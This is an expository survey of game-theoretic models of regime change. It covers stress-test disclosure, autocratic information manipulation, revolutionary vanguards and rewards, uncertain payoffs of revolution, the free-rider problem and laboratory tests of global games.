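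A pass-or-fail announcement is enough if public news cannot change the order of investors from most to least optimistic. This condition holds when errors are normally distributed, as in the revolt game. Investors then always follow a cutoff. If the investor at any cutoff would stay after each of several favourable messages, she would also stay after a single message that merged them, so the supervisor can replace all the favourable messages with "pass".

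Inostroza and Pavan give an example in which this condition fails. The bank's strength θ is uniform between −1 and 2, and investors stay if they think the bank will survive with a probability of at least, for example, 0.52. Each investor has either a high or a low signal. High signals are more likely in some ranges of θ and less likely in others, so a high signal makes an investor more optimistic overall but not within every range. If the supervisor only announces that θ is above 0, each investor puts the chance that it is above 1 at one half, and a run is an equilibrium. Suppose she also announces whether θ is between 5/6 and 7/6. If it isn't, investors with high signals put the chance that it is above 1 at 8/15, or about 0.53, and stay. Knowing this, the others stay too. If θ is in that range, investors with low signals are more optimistic and stay, and so those with high signals also stay.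 Every bank with positive strength then survives.

Even when a pass or fail is enough, a single cutoff that passes all the stronger banks and fails all the weaker ones may not be the best test. It is best if the supervisor cares sufficiently more about saving strong banks than weak ones. If she cares only about the probability of survival and investors' signals are precise, she does better with narrow, alternating bands of passes and fails among the weaker banks. If she passed one wide band, most investors in a bank within it would know that the bank was in the band, know that others knew it, and so on, and could coordinate on a run. A single cutoff is therefore not the best rule in the setting of Goldstein and Huang. But a test that failed a bank and passed a slightly weaker one would be hard to defend in public, and the supervisor would need to know the distribution of investors' private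 signals to design it.

In an earlier version of their paper, Inostroza and Pavan (2019) attribute the further gains from telling investors different things to "dividing-and-conquering" the market. Bank supervisors usually can't do this, but a government that controls the media might be able to.

### Who can keep to a rule

All these rules require the designer to keep her promise after she learns θ, even when she would rather break it. In the running example with σ = 0.1, a regime of strength 0.2 has promised to give up power. If it stayed, citizens would infer that its strength was above 0.31, and nobody would attack. Every regime with positive strength has the same reason to stay. If citizens expected all of them to stay, they would learn only that θ was above 0, and in the worst equilibrium regimes of strength up to about 0.5 would fall again.

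A bank supervisor is partly protected from this temptation because she can publish her methods in advance, tests many banks at once and repeatedly, and is usually not the one who fails. But passing a weak bank can still prevent a run today, and she may be blamed if a failing grade sets one off. Inostroza and Pavan assume commitment, though other work on stress tests drops this assumption and has a policy maker choose between full transparency and full secrecy once she knows the banks' condition.

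An autocrat is much harder to hold to a disclosure rule. No court would force a ruler to resign because a promised test had found him weak, and it is hard to think of a ruler who has made such a promise. Li and colleagues answer that he doesn't need to commit if the rule saves every regime, since no regime then gains from breaking it. He can achieve this by raising the cost of attacking far enough. With θ uniform between 0 and 1.1, a public rule saves every regime only if that cost is at least 0.91, and the rule then amounts to complete censorship. With private messages, a cost of 0.45 is enough. They think this helps explain why many modern autocrats rely more on manipulating information and less on terror than their twentieth-century predecessors did. The published version, *Global manipulation by local obfuscation* (2023), keeps the claim that the private rule can relieve the usual concern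 about commitment.

The argument shows that a ruler would not want to break the rule if citizens believed he was following it, but it does not explain why they would believe it. In the four-regime example, every regime survives under the rule. But if citizens suspect that the messages are unrelated to the regime's strength, they will ignore the messages, and a mass attack is again an equilibrium. A citizen sees only her own message, so she can't check whether the regime sent the others in the promised proportions. The comparison between terror and manipulation therefore depends on citizens trusting official procedure, and few autocracies have that trust.

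Citizens may also compare messages. In the example, someone who heard "0.9" and meets someone who heard "0.7" can infer that the strength is exactly 0.7. Li and colleagues reply that people often talk to those who received the same message, especially if the regime targets whole social circles, and that a small informed elite does not undo the effect unless the regime is very weak. But if the strength is 0.7, two citizens who meet at random have heard different messages 42 percent of the time. The rule therefore depends on citizens being both poorly informed and divided.

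Other models need less commitment because the designer acts repeatedly. In *Informational Puts*, she stays silent while people choose the action she prefers and releases inconclusive public information only if they start to switch away from it. This policy remains best for her at every later moment, so she has no reason to abandon it. In *Diffusing Coordination Risk*, Basak and Zhou (2020) study people who decide at different times without seeing what others did. The designer discourages attacks with frequent public tests of the regime's viability.

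Reputation might also replace a formal commitment. In *Reputation in Repeated Global Games of Regime Change with Exit* (2024), the regime decides only after a revolt has failed whether to take costly measures that make revolt harder, so it is tempted to skip them. If everyone knows the regime's strength, almost any division of payoffs can be an equilibrium when the game is repeated. Neither the regime's concern for its reputation nor private differences in citizens' beliefs narrows this range much by itself. The model is about repression rather than disclosure, but disclosure poses a similar problem. A ruler will be honest about a weakness that could end his rule now only if he cares enough about what later generations of citizens will believe.

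## Leaders and violence as signals to potential rebels

Revolutionary groups can also use armed attacks to change what citizens believe about a revolt's chances. If guerrillas keep striking a garrison town and nobody betrays them, a citizen may conclude that many of her neighbours would join a revolt. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models this idea with a vanguard, a small group of extremists that uses violence to persuade citizens that the government is widely disliked.

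### Violence as evidence of discontent

In this model, everyone knows the regime's strength θ, which lies between 0 and 1. Citizens are instead uncertain about one another's feelings. Each citizen's hostility to the government, hᵢ, is the average hostility h plus a personal deviation, and both are normally distributed. She knows her own hostility but not the average. Her payoffs are:

| | Regime survives | Regime falls |
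|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 0 | (1 − γ)hᵢ |
| Join | −c | hᵢ − c |

Everyone who dislikes the regime gains from its fall, but a share γ of the gain goes only to those who took part. The rest drops out of the decision, so a citizen joins if

γhᵢ · Pr(regime falls) ≥ c.

Angrier citizens are more willing to join a rebellion because they care more about the outcome and because they take their own anger as a sign that others are angry too.

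Before citizens decide, the vanguard chooses a costly effort t. It knows no more about h than the public does. The violence that everyone then sees is

v = t + h + η,

where η is luck. Violence rises with h because fighters depend on the population for shelter, recruits and silence. Citizens expect some effort t* and subtract it, which leaves h + η, a public signal of average hostility. They can subtract exactly the right amount because the vanguard, like the workers in Holmström's model, doesn't know the quality it is trying to exaggerate. The opposition leader whose counter-propaganda Lukyanov and Makhmudova study does have such knowledge.

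Suppose that citizens join if their hostility is at least ĥ, and that σ is the standard deviation of the personal differences. The regime falls if h is at least ĥ + σΦ⁻¹(θ). The citizen at the cutoff must be indifferent, so

γĥ · Pr(h ≥ ĥ + σΦ⁻¹(θ) | ĥ, v − t*) = c.

Raising ĥ makes the marginal citizen angrier and more optimistic about the others, but it also means fewer of them join. The left side therefore rises and then falls, crossing c either twice or not at all.

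For example, suppose θ = 0.5, γ = 0.5, c = 0.2, all the variances are 1, and citizens initially expect h to be 1. A citizen's best estimate of h is then the simple average of 1, her own hostility and v − t*. The table shows a society where h really is 1 and only the vanguard's luck varies. It uses the lower of the two cutoffs because the higher one is unstable.

| Violence compared with the expected level | Citizens join if their hostility is above | Share who join |
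|---|---|---|
| 0.5 lower | nobody joins | 0% |
| 0.4 lower | 0.80 | 58% |
| As expected | 0.58 | 66% |
| 1 higher | 0.45 | 71% |

The regime falls in the last three rows. Citizens follow the same rule in every row, but the campaign is slightly more successful in the second row than in the first, and this is enough to change the outcome from no revolt to a successful one. Revolts can also fail. If h is 0.5 and good luck raises violence to the expected level, 47 percent join, which is just too few.

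### Why the same society can have a revolt or none

There is always a second equilibrium in which nobody joins, however much violence there is. Everyone knows that θ is above 0, so even the angriest citizen would lose c by revolting alone. Unlike the basic revolt game, this one has no citizens for whom attacking is best regardless of what the others do, so iterated elimination of dominated strategies can start only with citizens who don't want the regime to fall.

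If citizens never join, violence is useless and the vanguard makes the minimum effort. If they use the lower cutoff whenever one exists, the vanguard raises its effort until the cost of a little more equals the resulting gain in the probability of success. This second equilibrium exists if that cost rises steeply enough. Bueno de Mesquita proves that these are the only equilibria if citizens don't use the unstable cutoff and don't switch between the lower cutoff and never joining as violence varies. The last restriction is meant to isolate what violence reveals about hostility by ruling out attacks that work as a focal point, an event that leads everyone to expect everyone else to act. Which equilibrium a society plays then depends on its history and culture.

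In a 2014 article, he asked whether uncertainty about the regime's strength would remove the equilibrium without revolt. *Regime Change and Equilibrium Multiplicity*, a set of slides on that article by Giorgini (2021), explains that it does if citizens think θ is likely enough to be below 0. But a citizen must then expect a participant's reward for joining a revolt that was not needed to bring down the regime, which is hard to justify. This criticism also applies to the basic revolt game. It is weaker if some committed citizens always attack, because she then has a real revolt to join. In a separate abstract, Giorgini concludes that the 2010 results depend crucially on the particular payoffs.

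### What the link between violence and revolution measures

Algeria's National Liberation Front, the Montoneros in Argentina and Russian terrorists all used violence before much larger uprisings. Their violence may not have helped cause those uprisings, because in the model vanguard violence is correlated with uprisings even if vanguards have no effect.

Suppose two societies both have h = 1. In one, citizens are ready to join, so the vanguard fights and typically 66 percent turn out. In the other, citizens never join, so the vanguard hardly fights. The vanguard in the first society fights because citizens are ready to respond, and more violence in the second would change nothing. An observer who compared the two might therefore wrongly credit violence with the whole 66-point difference in turnout.

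Comparing only societies that are ready to revolt would also mislead. Suppose h is 1 in one society and 2 in another, with average luck in both. Violence is higher by 1 in the second, and 94 percent join instead of 66 percent. But when luck alone raised violence by 1, turnout rose by only 5 points. The other 23 points come from the hostility that made the violence easier to produce.

On average, the vanguard's effort has no effect on the chance of revolution. If citizens knew that it had made the minimum effort, they would subtract less from the violence they observed and learn just as much about h. The vanguard fights anyway because citizens expect it to. If it secretly reduced its effort by 0.5 in the example, they would attribute the lower violence to a more contented population and stay home. The zero effect is a benchmark that assumes violence only conveys information. In an extension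 where attacks also weaken the regime, they raise the chance of revolution on average.

Bueno de Mesquita uses the two equilibria to defend theories that trace revolutions to conditions such as foreign pressure or a weak state. Critics, including the political scientist Barbara Geddes, object that these conditions are far more common than revolutions. In the model, the conditions matter only where citizens are ready to join a revolt. Russians rose in 1905 and failed, then succeeded in 1917 after the First World War had weakened the state. This fits a society that stayed in the same equilibrium while θ and c fell. But without independent evidence about the equilibrium, a theorist could use this defence to excuse any failed prediction.

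He suggests that researchers either study changes within one country, if countries rarely switch equilibria, or treat an active vanguard as a sign that citizens are ready to join. The second approach works only if vanguards don't form for other reasons, such as attracting foreign attention. Neither approach deals with changes in hostility over time. In the model, luck is the only factor that changes violence without changing anything else, so a cleaner test would compare attacks that succeeded by chance with attacks that failed by chance.

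Violence may also be a sign of weakness. In *Rebel Tactics* (Bueno de Mesquita 2013), rebel leaders choose between conventional fighting, which needs many recruits; irregular tactics such as terrorism, which need fewer; and withdrawal. A government campaign that reduces the number of recruits can push rebels into irregular tactics, so a rise in terrorist attacks may mean that the rebels are losing. The raw correlation between violence and rebel success could therefore be positive or negative. Data on coups pose a related problem, which is why *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* models coup attempts and their success together.

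### Rewards for different degrees of participation

Leaders can also change how much people value taking part. *Inspiring Regime Change* (Morris and Shadmehr, 2023) studies a leader who does this through speeches, sermons and pamphlets. The reward for taking part is what the political scientist Elisabeth Wood called "pleasure in agency", the pride in having helped to make history that she found among insurgents in El Salvador. People feel it only if their movement wins.

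Each citizen chooses an effort e, from wearing a coloured ribbon to taking up arms. This effort costs her C(e) whether or not the revolution succeeds, and brings a reward B(e) only if the regime falls, which happens if total effort reaches θ. A citizen who thinks the revolution will succeed with probability p therefore expects a payoff of pB(e) − C(e). The leader sets B(e) for every e before anyone learns about θ, and no reward can exceed M, a limit set by the leader's charisma and the culture. Citizens then receive private signals about θ, as in the basic game.

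The leader would like to ask more of optimistic citizens, but she can't tell who they are. If she honours every contribution equally, everyone makes the smallest one, but if she honours only great sacrifices, few people contribute. Economists call this a screening problem, and a firm faces one when it sets prices without knowing what each customer would pay.

To solve it, the leader needs to know how optimism varies among citizens. When the regime's strength is exactly at the threshold, the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the signal errors. This is closely related to the earlier result that the citizen at the cutoff considers every turnout equally likely. If e*(p) is the effort of a citizen with optimism p, the threshold is the average effort:

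θ* = ∫₀¹ e*(p) dp.

Suppose first that each unit of effort costs c. If the leader gives the full reward M for effort ê and nothing for less, citizens whose optimism p is at least cê/M take part, and total effort is ê(1 − cê/M). The leader does best by setting ê = M/(2c). Half the citizens then take part when the regime is at the threshold θ*, which equals M/(4c). No more elaborate scheme gives a higher threshold. If the leader could see each citizen's optimism, she could double it.

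If extra effort becomes increasingly costly, the best scheme rewards intermediate contributions too. All citizens with p of at least one half make the same maximum effort ē, and those below choose e so that

C′(e) = (2p)² C′(ē).

If the first bit of effort has a positive marginal cost, the most pessimistic citizens do nothing. The table uses C(e) = e² and M = 1.

| Citizen's estimate of the chance of success | Effort | Cost, whatever happens | Reward if the regime falls |
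|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 40% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 50% or more | 0.61 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

Rewards rise faster than effort, so a citizen who makes a quarter of the maximum effort gets only an eighth of the maximum reward. Regimes with strength up to 0.41 fall. If the reward were the square root of effort, which rewards small contributions more, only regimes with strength up to 0.24 would fall.

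The people who risk the most are the most confident of success, and Morris and Shadmehr call them the vanguard. In the basic version, citizens differ only in their signals, so the vanguard need not be angrier or more ideological than others. Someone certain of success would sacrifice more than 0.61 for the full reward, but a leader who demanded more would lose effort from citizens who put the chance of success near one half.

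Morris and Shadmehr compare this group with the Sons of Liberty in the American Revolution and with Lenin's professional revolutionaries. Any theory in which some people do more than others would fit these cases. Morris and Shadmehr's distinctive prediction is that people with different degrees of confidence make the same maximum effort. They quote Lenin's demand that revolutionary organisations efface distinctions of trade and profession, but this is not evidence for that prediction.

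Effort is more concentrated when the regime is stronger, so narrowly won revolutions should depend more on a few people than easy victories do. The working paper states the reverse at one point, which contradicts its own proposition. Differences among potential rebels hurt the movement. If citizens vary in how strongly they respond to the leader's rewards, the threshold in the case with constant costs (M = c = 1) falls from 0.25 towards about 0.20 as the variation grows. A ruler may therefore gain by dividing his opponents, although other theories find that inequality between rich and poor makes revolution more likely.

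### Changing beliefs, changing motives and free riding

George Washington's army illustrates both mechanisms. In December 1776, with enlistments about to expire, he asked his soldiers to stay one more month for the sake of liberty and their country, and they stayed. After his victory at Trenton, the loyalist Nicholas Cresswell wrote that people who had thought the cause lost were "all liberty mad again". The speech mainly made service more honourable, while the victory made success seem more likely. The two mechanisms reinforce each other because a citizen's expected reward is the reward multiplied by the probability of getting it.

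The models differ in how much a leader can do. Bueno de Mesquita's vanguard has no effect if citizens expect nobody to join, whereas a higher M always raises the threshold in Morris and Shadmehr's model. The difference arises mainly because Morris and Shadmehr allow θ to be below 0, and has little to do with whether leaders influence beliefs or motives. Allowing θ to be below 0 leaves only one equilibrium in which optimists make at least as much effort as pessimists.

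Both models avoid the free-rider problem by assuming that participants get something others don't. In Bueno de Mesquita's model this is the share γ, which might represent privileges under the new government or the satisfaction of having taken part. In the example with violence at the expected level, reducing γ from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers turnout from 66 to 50 percent, and at 0.39 nobody joins. Morris and Shadmehr leave out the benefits that everyone would enjoy and ask how a leader should distribute the private rewards. Their model can explain who contributes most, but it assumes that leaders can create such pride.

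*Rebel Motivations and Repression* (Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr 2022) compares pride with material rewards as motives for rebellion. Successful rebels must divide material rewards, whereas one rebel's pride doesn't reduce another's. When repression keeps some people home, the others can therefore expect a larger share of any material rewards, so repression has less effect on groups that fight for material gain.

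Rebels can also free ride by letting someone else go first. *Vanguards in Revolution*, by Shadmehr and Bernhardt, studies two citizens who each have private news about the value of a revolution and can revolt now or wait. Going first signals good news but risks punishment, while waiting avoids that risk and lets a citizen learn from the other's choice. An established vanguard, without which no revolution could succeed, can't wait for anyone else, so it is more willing to start. Its decision to revolt is therefore weaker evidence that the revolution is worth joining, and revolts without an established leader are more likely to succeed once started. A very radical vanguard would revolt on even poorer news and attract fewer followers, so a government may prefer it to a moderate one.

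## Citizens unsure whether a new regime would be better

In the models so far, citizens know what they would gain if the regime fell and are unsure only whether it will fall. But revolutions often disappoint the people who make them. In *Collective Action with Uncertain Payoffs* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2011), citizens have private, imperfect information about whether a new regime would be better than the old one. In this model, a citizen who learns that others are eager to revolt may become less willing to join them.

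Shadmehr and Bernhardt's later paper on the same game, *When Can Citizen Communication Hinder Successful Revolution?*, is motivated by the Arab Spring. Egypt became a military dictatorship, and Syria and Yemen fell into civil war. In a spring 2013 survey, fewer than 13 percent of Egyptians considered the Arab Spring a victory. In interviews, many Jordanians opposed a change of regime because they feared that Jordan would lose American support under an anti-American government.

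### Two citizens and an uncertain prize

Two citizens decide at the same time whether to revolt, and the revolution succeeds only if both do. Success gives each of them R, the value of life under the new regime. Otherwise the status quo continues, which is worth s to each, and a citizen who revolted alone also suffers a punishment µ.

| | The other revolts | The other stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt | R | s − µ |
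| Stay home | s | s |

Nobody knows R, which is normally distributed with mean 0. Each citizen's private signal is R plus an independent, normally distributed error. A high signal now encourages revolt. In the examples below, R and both errors have variance 1. A citizen with signal x then expects R to be x/2. If she could also see the other citizen's signal y, she would expect R to be (x + y)/3.

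Suppose the other citizen revolts if his signal is above k. A citizen with signal x gains from revolting if

Pr(he revolts | x) · (E[R | x, he revolts] − s) > Pr(he stays home | x) · µ.

The term E[R | x, he revolts] is her estimate of R given her own signal x and his decision to revolt. If he revolts, she can infer that his signal was above his cutoff k, which raises her estimate of R. In equilibrium, both citizens use the same cutoff, and a citizen whose signal is at the cutoff is indifferent between revolting and not revolting.

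With s = 0 and µ = 0.1, the cutoff is about −0.41. A citizen with this signal expects the new regime to be worth −0.21, which is worse than the old one, but she is still willing to revolt. She thinks the other citizen will revolt with probability 57 percent, and if he does, her estimate of R rises to 0.08. If he stays home, she loses only 0.1. When she revolts, the outcome depends on his information. Shadmehr and Bernhardt call this the "learning-in-equilibrium" incentive.

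### When eager allies discourage

The better the signal the other citizen needs before he revolts, the more his participation reveals about R, but the less likely he is to participate. If he revolts on almost any signal, his participation is nearly certain and reveals almost nothing. The table shows how this affects a citizen whose own signal is 0, again with s = 0 and µ = 0.1.

| The other revolts if his signal is above | Chance that he revolts | Expected value of R if he does | Her gain from revolting |
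|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0.84 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| −0.3 | 60% | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 79% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| −2 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| any level | 100% | 0 | 0 |

As long as the other citizen's cutoff stays above −0.3, lowering it makes her more willing to revolt, as in the standard game. Below −0.3, their actions are strategic substitutes, so lowering it further makes her less willing. If he lowers his cutoff k slightly, he also revolts when his signal is k. In those cases she would have revolted alone and received s − µ, but now she gets a revolution worth (x + k)/3 on average, where x is her own signal. The change helps her only if (x + k)/3 is greater than s − µ. It is not for a citizen whose signal is at the equilibrium cutoff of −0.41, so she would be more willing to revolt if her ally were a little more cautious.

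Punishment makes citizens' actions more complementary, because it makes revolting alone worse. In this example, actions are complements at the equilibrium cutoff once µ is above about 0.19. The standard assumption of complementarity therefore suits dangerous revolts better than low-risk ones. It also suits the late stages of a conflict, when brutality by the security forces has left no doubt that the regime should go.

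### Talking before the revolt

If citizens lack only confidence in each other, sharing information never hurts them. In the standard game, citizens who share information learn the regime's strength and can overthrow any regime with strength below 1. In a two-citizen version of Bueno de Mesquita's game, where each citizen knows what the revolution is worth to her but not to the other, sharing information always makes success more likely. Both results assume that citizens who can talk coordinate on revolting whenever it is worthwhile.

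Talking has different effects when citizens are uncertain about a shared R. It still removes the risk of revolting alone, but it also removes the incentive to revolt in order to use the other's information, and it gives each citizen a better estimate of R. If the status quo is worse than an average revolution, citizens who know little will usually revolt. Only bad news about the alternative can stop them, and more information makes such news possible. The table gives the probability of a successful revolution.

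| Value of the status quo, s | Citizens share their signals | Signals stay private, µ = 0.1 | Signals stay private, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 89% | 90% | 87% |
| 0 | 50% | 46% | 0% |
| 1 | 11% | 5% | 0% |

Shadmehr and Bernhardt prove that a sufficiently bad regime is safer if its citizens share their signals. With two citizens the effect is small, only one percentage point for a bad regime that punishes lightly. It can be much larger in a crowd, where pooling everyone's signals reveals R exactly. Suppose half the population must revolt, s is −1 and µ is 0.1. If citizens keep their signals private, the revolution succeeds whenever R is above about −2.2, which happens 98.5 percent of the time. If they share them, it succeeds only when R is above −1, which happens 84 percent of the time. The additional revolutions that succeed when signals are private all leave people worse off.

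The 2011 paper also considers replacing the two private signals with one public signal of the same accuracy. With s = 0, both citizens revolt if the public signal is above 0, whereas with private signals the cutoff is below 0 as long as µ is less than about 0.33. Less accurate information can also encourage revolt. At s = −1, doubling the standard deviation of the errors in the shared signals raises the chance of revolution from 89 to 96 percent.

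Shadmehr and Bernhardt suggest that the Shah of Iran might have gained from allowing his opponents to talk. Khomeini's 1970 treatise said plainly that the clergy would control an Islamic state, but few people read it because the regime suppressed it, and secular groups went on seeing him as an ally. They also cite Syria, which unblocked Facebook and YouTube in early 2011, but this is weaker evidence because a government might unblock the sites simply to appease the public. Their argument also requires citizens to be honest with each other. Two people with the same interests have reason to be, but the factions of a revolutionary coalition may not.

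### The punishment dilemma

Shadmehr and Bernhardt find that harsher punishment can lead to more punishment. The two-citizen game shows how this can happen. At s = −1, nearly everyone is willing to revolt, so a citizen rarely revolts alone.

| Punishment µ | Citizens revolt if their signal is above | Both revolt | Exactly one revolts and suffers the punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.22 | 90% | 9% |
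| 0.5 | −2.03 | 87% | 11% |
| 1.0 | −1.69 | 81% | 15% |
| 1.5 | nobody revolts | 0% | 0% |

A harsher penalty makes both citizens more cautious, so one more often acts while the other holds back. The regime is safer, but it punishes more people unless the penalty is severe enough to end revolt. A ruler who dislikes carrying out punishments, perhaps because they anger foreign lenders, may therefore prefer either a light penalty or one that ends revolt to anything in between.

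The 2011 paper also finds that protest and repression can be positively correlated, so such a correlation in the data does not by itself show that citizens read repression as a sign of fear.

### Which kind of uncertainty leaves one outcome

As in Bueno de Mesquita's vanguard model, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody revolts, because even a citizen with a very high signal would lose µ by revolting alone.

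Giorgini presents a version from Bueno de Mesquita's 2014 article in which citizens know the regime's strength but are unsure what its fall would be worth. Apart from borderline cases, this version has either three equilibria in cutoff strategies or only one, in which nobody revolts. If citizens are instead unsure of the regime's strength, there is always an equilibrium with some revolt. It is the only equilibrium if private signals are precise enough, and the condition for this is the same as with public signals.

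Whether the equilibrium is unique depends less on what citizens are uncertain about than on whether some of them would attack alone. Shadmehr's *Protest Puzzles* sets out a standard model in which everyone knows the regime's strength θ but citizens are unsure of each other's costs of protest. Some of these costs are negative, because some people want to express their anger whatever happens. If taking part in a successful revolution is worth 1, there is a single equilibrium, in which citizens protest if their cost is below 1 − θ. The citizens with negative costs help make it unique, as the possibility that the regime collapses without an attack does in the basic game.

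Assuming a unique outcome therefore means assuming that citizens believe either that the regime might collapse on its own or that some of their neighbours would march alone. Where neither belief is plausible, as in a well-policed dictatorship that arrests every lone demonstrator, a hated regime may last simply because everyone expects it to. A small change in conditions may then have a very large effect. In the two-citizen game with s = 0, raising µ from 0.48 to 0.49 reduces the highest possible chance of a successful revolution from about 16 percent to zero. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* separates the desirability of an overthrow from its feasibility, but it relies on a unique equilibrium to estimate either from data.

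### The free-rider objection

Two citizens who are both needed for a revolt cannot leave the work to each other, but people in a crowd can. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1971 that a successful revolution benefits everyone, including those who stayed home, while one person's participation is a burden to that person and has a negligible effect on the outcome. By this argument, nobody in a large society should take part. The basic revolt game avoids this conclusion because it counts only the payoffs that go exclusively to participants.

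Theorists disagree about what those benefits are. *Rational Choice Round Robin and Rebellion* contrasts Tullock, who thought that people rebel for private rewards, with Edward Muller and Karl-Dieter Opp, who found it implausible that most rebels are mercenaries or looters and argued that people do rebel for public goods. Many formal models instead assume a psychological reward, which may depend on success, like the pride that Morris and Shadmehr's leader inspires, or come from the act of protest itself. Shadmehr objects that neither assumption resolves the paradox, because if participants receive something that others don't, or if protest is its own reward, Tullock's premises are false and the paradox doesn't arise.

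His own answer accepts the premises and adds that people care about each other. A citizen in his model protests only for the chance that her participation decides the outcome. Suppose there are N other citizens with related but privately known costs, and that beforehand they regard every average cost as equally likely. As in the basic game, the citizen at the cutoff then considers every level of turnout equally likely. The number of others who protest can be anything from 0 to N, and exactly one of these numbers makes her decisive, so the probability is 1/(N + 1). If she values the revolution at b₀ for herself plus b₁ for each other citizen, she protests if her cost is below

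(b₀ + b₁N)/(N + 1).

Suppose a citizen's own gain, b₀, is 1, and b₁ is the value she places on each other citizen's gain. If b₁ is 0 and there are a million other citizens, she accepts a cost of at most a millionth of her own gain. If b₁ is 0.01, she accepts a cost of up to about 0.01. This limit hardly changes as the population grows, because the number of people she would help rises as fast as her influence falls. Concern for others can therefore explain low-risk protest. It is a weaker explanation for a revolt that may end in prison, unless people care far more about strangers than this or expect an enormous gain.

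People who protest to affect the outcome also weigh what will happen if they wait. *Collective Procrastination and Protest Cycles* (Gieczewski and Kocak, 2023) models partly altruistic citizens who have repeated opportunities to protest. How willing they are to protest today depends on how they expect life under the regime to go, so a change in those expectations alone can set off a revolt.

### Easy goals, hard goals and strong regimes

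Free riding is a second reason protests may be substitutes. A citizen who wants to be decisive cares whether turnout will be close to the number required. Suppose that exactly 20 of 100 others must protest for her to be decisive. If each of them protests with probability 10 percent, the chance of this is 0.1 percent. It rises to 10 percent if they protest with probability 20 percent, and falls to 0.8 percent at 30 percent. So when she already expects more than enough people to protest, learning that the crowd will be bigger gives her less reason to join.

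In Shadmehr's equilibrium with normally distributed differences in cost, actions are substitutes if success requires less than half the population and complements if it requires more. He uses this to explain why students in a Hong Kong experiment became less likely to protest after learning that others were more likely to. The march had modest aims, such as keeping the democracy movement alive, whereas the Iranian protesters of 1978 wanted to bring down the Shah. The equilibrium exists only if costs differ enough between citizens. If costs are too similar, someone with a very low cost infers that nearly everyone else will go and may stay home.

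The prediction that stronger regimes fall less often is more robust than strategic complementarity. It holds in Shadmehr's model when citizens have no prior information about the average cost. It also holds in another version, where the new regime's unknown value is the same for everyone and participants get a small extra payoff. In that version, a stronger regime falls only when more people have good news, so its fall is stronger evidence that the new regime is valuable. This makes citizens more willing to revolt, but not enough to reverse the prediction.

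An informative prior can reverse this result. Shadmehr gives an example with 1,000 other citizens who value each other's gains as much as their own. Costs are zero on average, so most people expect a large turnout. If the share of citizens needed for a revolution rises from 60 to 80 percent, the chance of revolution rises from about 84 to 87 percent, because each citizen thinks it more likely that she is needed. He calls this "the strength of weak states". The example depends on a degree of altruism few people have, and the effect is small even then.

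## Laboratory tests of the attack game

Researchers cannot observe exactly how strong a dictatorship is or what each protester believes about it, so they can rarely tell from a real uprising whether citizens reason as global games assume. In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the regime's strength, decides who learns what, and pays participants according to the game's rules. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* notes that direct tests of the theory have mostly been laboratory experiments.

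### Public and private information in groups of fifteen

The best-known test is Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels's *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), a working paper that became *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). They recruited 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona and ran 25 sessions of fifteen people each.

For every decision, a computer drew a number Y between 10 and 90, representing the weakness of the regime. The students read neutral instructions and chose between "A" (staying out), which paid a safe 20 or 50 points, and "B" (attacking), which paid Y points if enough people chose it and nothing otherwise. In most sessions, an attack needed 15(80 − Y)/60 people, rounded up, so eight of the fifteen had to join when Y was 50. People should therefore attack when Y is high, and a lower cutoff means a group more willing to attack. In the basic revolt game,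 by contrast, citizens attack when their signals are low.

In the public sessions, every student saw Y. In the private sessions, each student saw a different number within 10 of Y. Students made ten decisions in each of sixteen rounds and learned the results after every round. The safe payoff changed after the eighth round.

If everyone sees Y and the safe payoff is 20, both a full attack and no attack are equilibria whenever Y is between 20 and 76. In the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which pays everybody most, students attack whenever Y is above 20. The global-game prediction is a cutoff of 44, which comes from the belief that every turnout is equally likely. When Y is 44, an attack needs nine people to succeed. A student who thinks the number of others attacking is equally likely to be anything from zero to fourteen gives the attack a 7 in 15 chance of success. Attacking is then worth 20.5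 points on average, slightly more than the safe 20. Just below 44, an attack needs ten people, and the average falls to 17.6.

About 72 percent of newcomers used cutoffs sensibly in the first round without being told to, and 92 percent did over the whole experiment. The table shows the students' average cutoffs in the last four rounds at each safe payoff.

| Safe payoff | Attackers needed when Y is 50 | Public: global-game prediction | Public: observed | Private: prediction | Private: observed |
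|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 44.0 | 37.8 | 41.8 | 42.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 32.4 | 29.8 |
| 50 | 8 | 64.0 | 52.6 | 66.0 | 57.0 |
| 50 | 5 | 60.0 | 53.0 | 61.0 | 55.2 |

As the theory predicts, students were more cautious when staying out paid more and when an attack needed more people. With private information and a safe payoff of 20, their cutoffs were also close to the predicted values. At a safe payoff of 50, however, students were much bolder than predicted, and with public information they were bolder than predicted in every row.

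Morris and Shin suggested that people might act as if every turnout were equally likely. In the public sessions, a more optimistic rule fits better, in which a student thinks that each of the others will attack with probability two thirds. This rule implies cutoffs of 40, 23.5, 52 and 50 in the four rows. Heinemann and colleagues chose two thirds after seeing the data, so the fit describes what students did but does not yet test the rule.

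### Whether public information made attacks unpredictable

Groups with public information differed from one another only slightly more than groups with private information did, although theory allows many outcomes in the public sessions and only one in the private sessions. With a safe payoff of 20 and the harder requirement, attacks began to succeed at numbers between about 33 and 48 in the nine public groups of newcomers, and between about 38 and 50 in the ten private groups.

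Attacks were also fairly predictable within each group. Heinemann and colleagues found that the range of Y in which attacks sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded was about 2.6 points wide with public information and 3.7 with private information. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because private signals are random and a few unlucky draws can change the result. The working paper concludes that public information makes attacks slightly more predictable, while the 2004 article finds them about equally predictable in both conditions.

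Public information lowered the number at which attacks began to succeed by about 2.5 points, which raises the chance of a successful attack by about 3 percentage points in this design.

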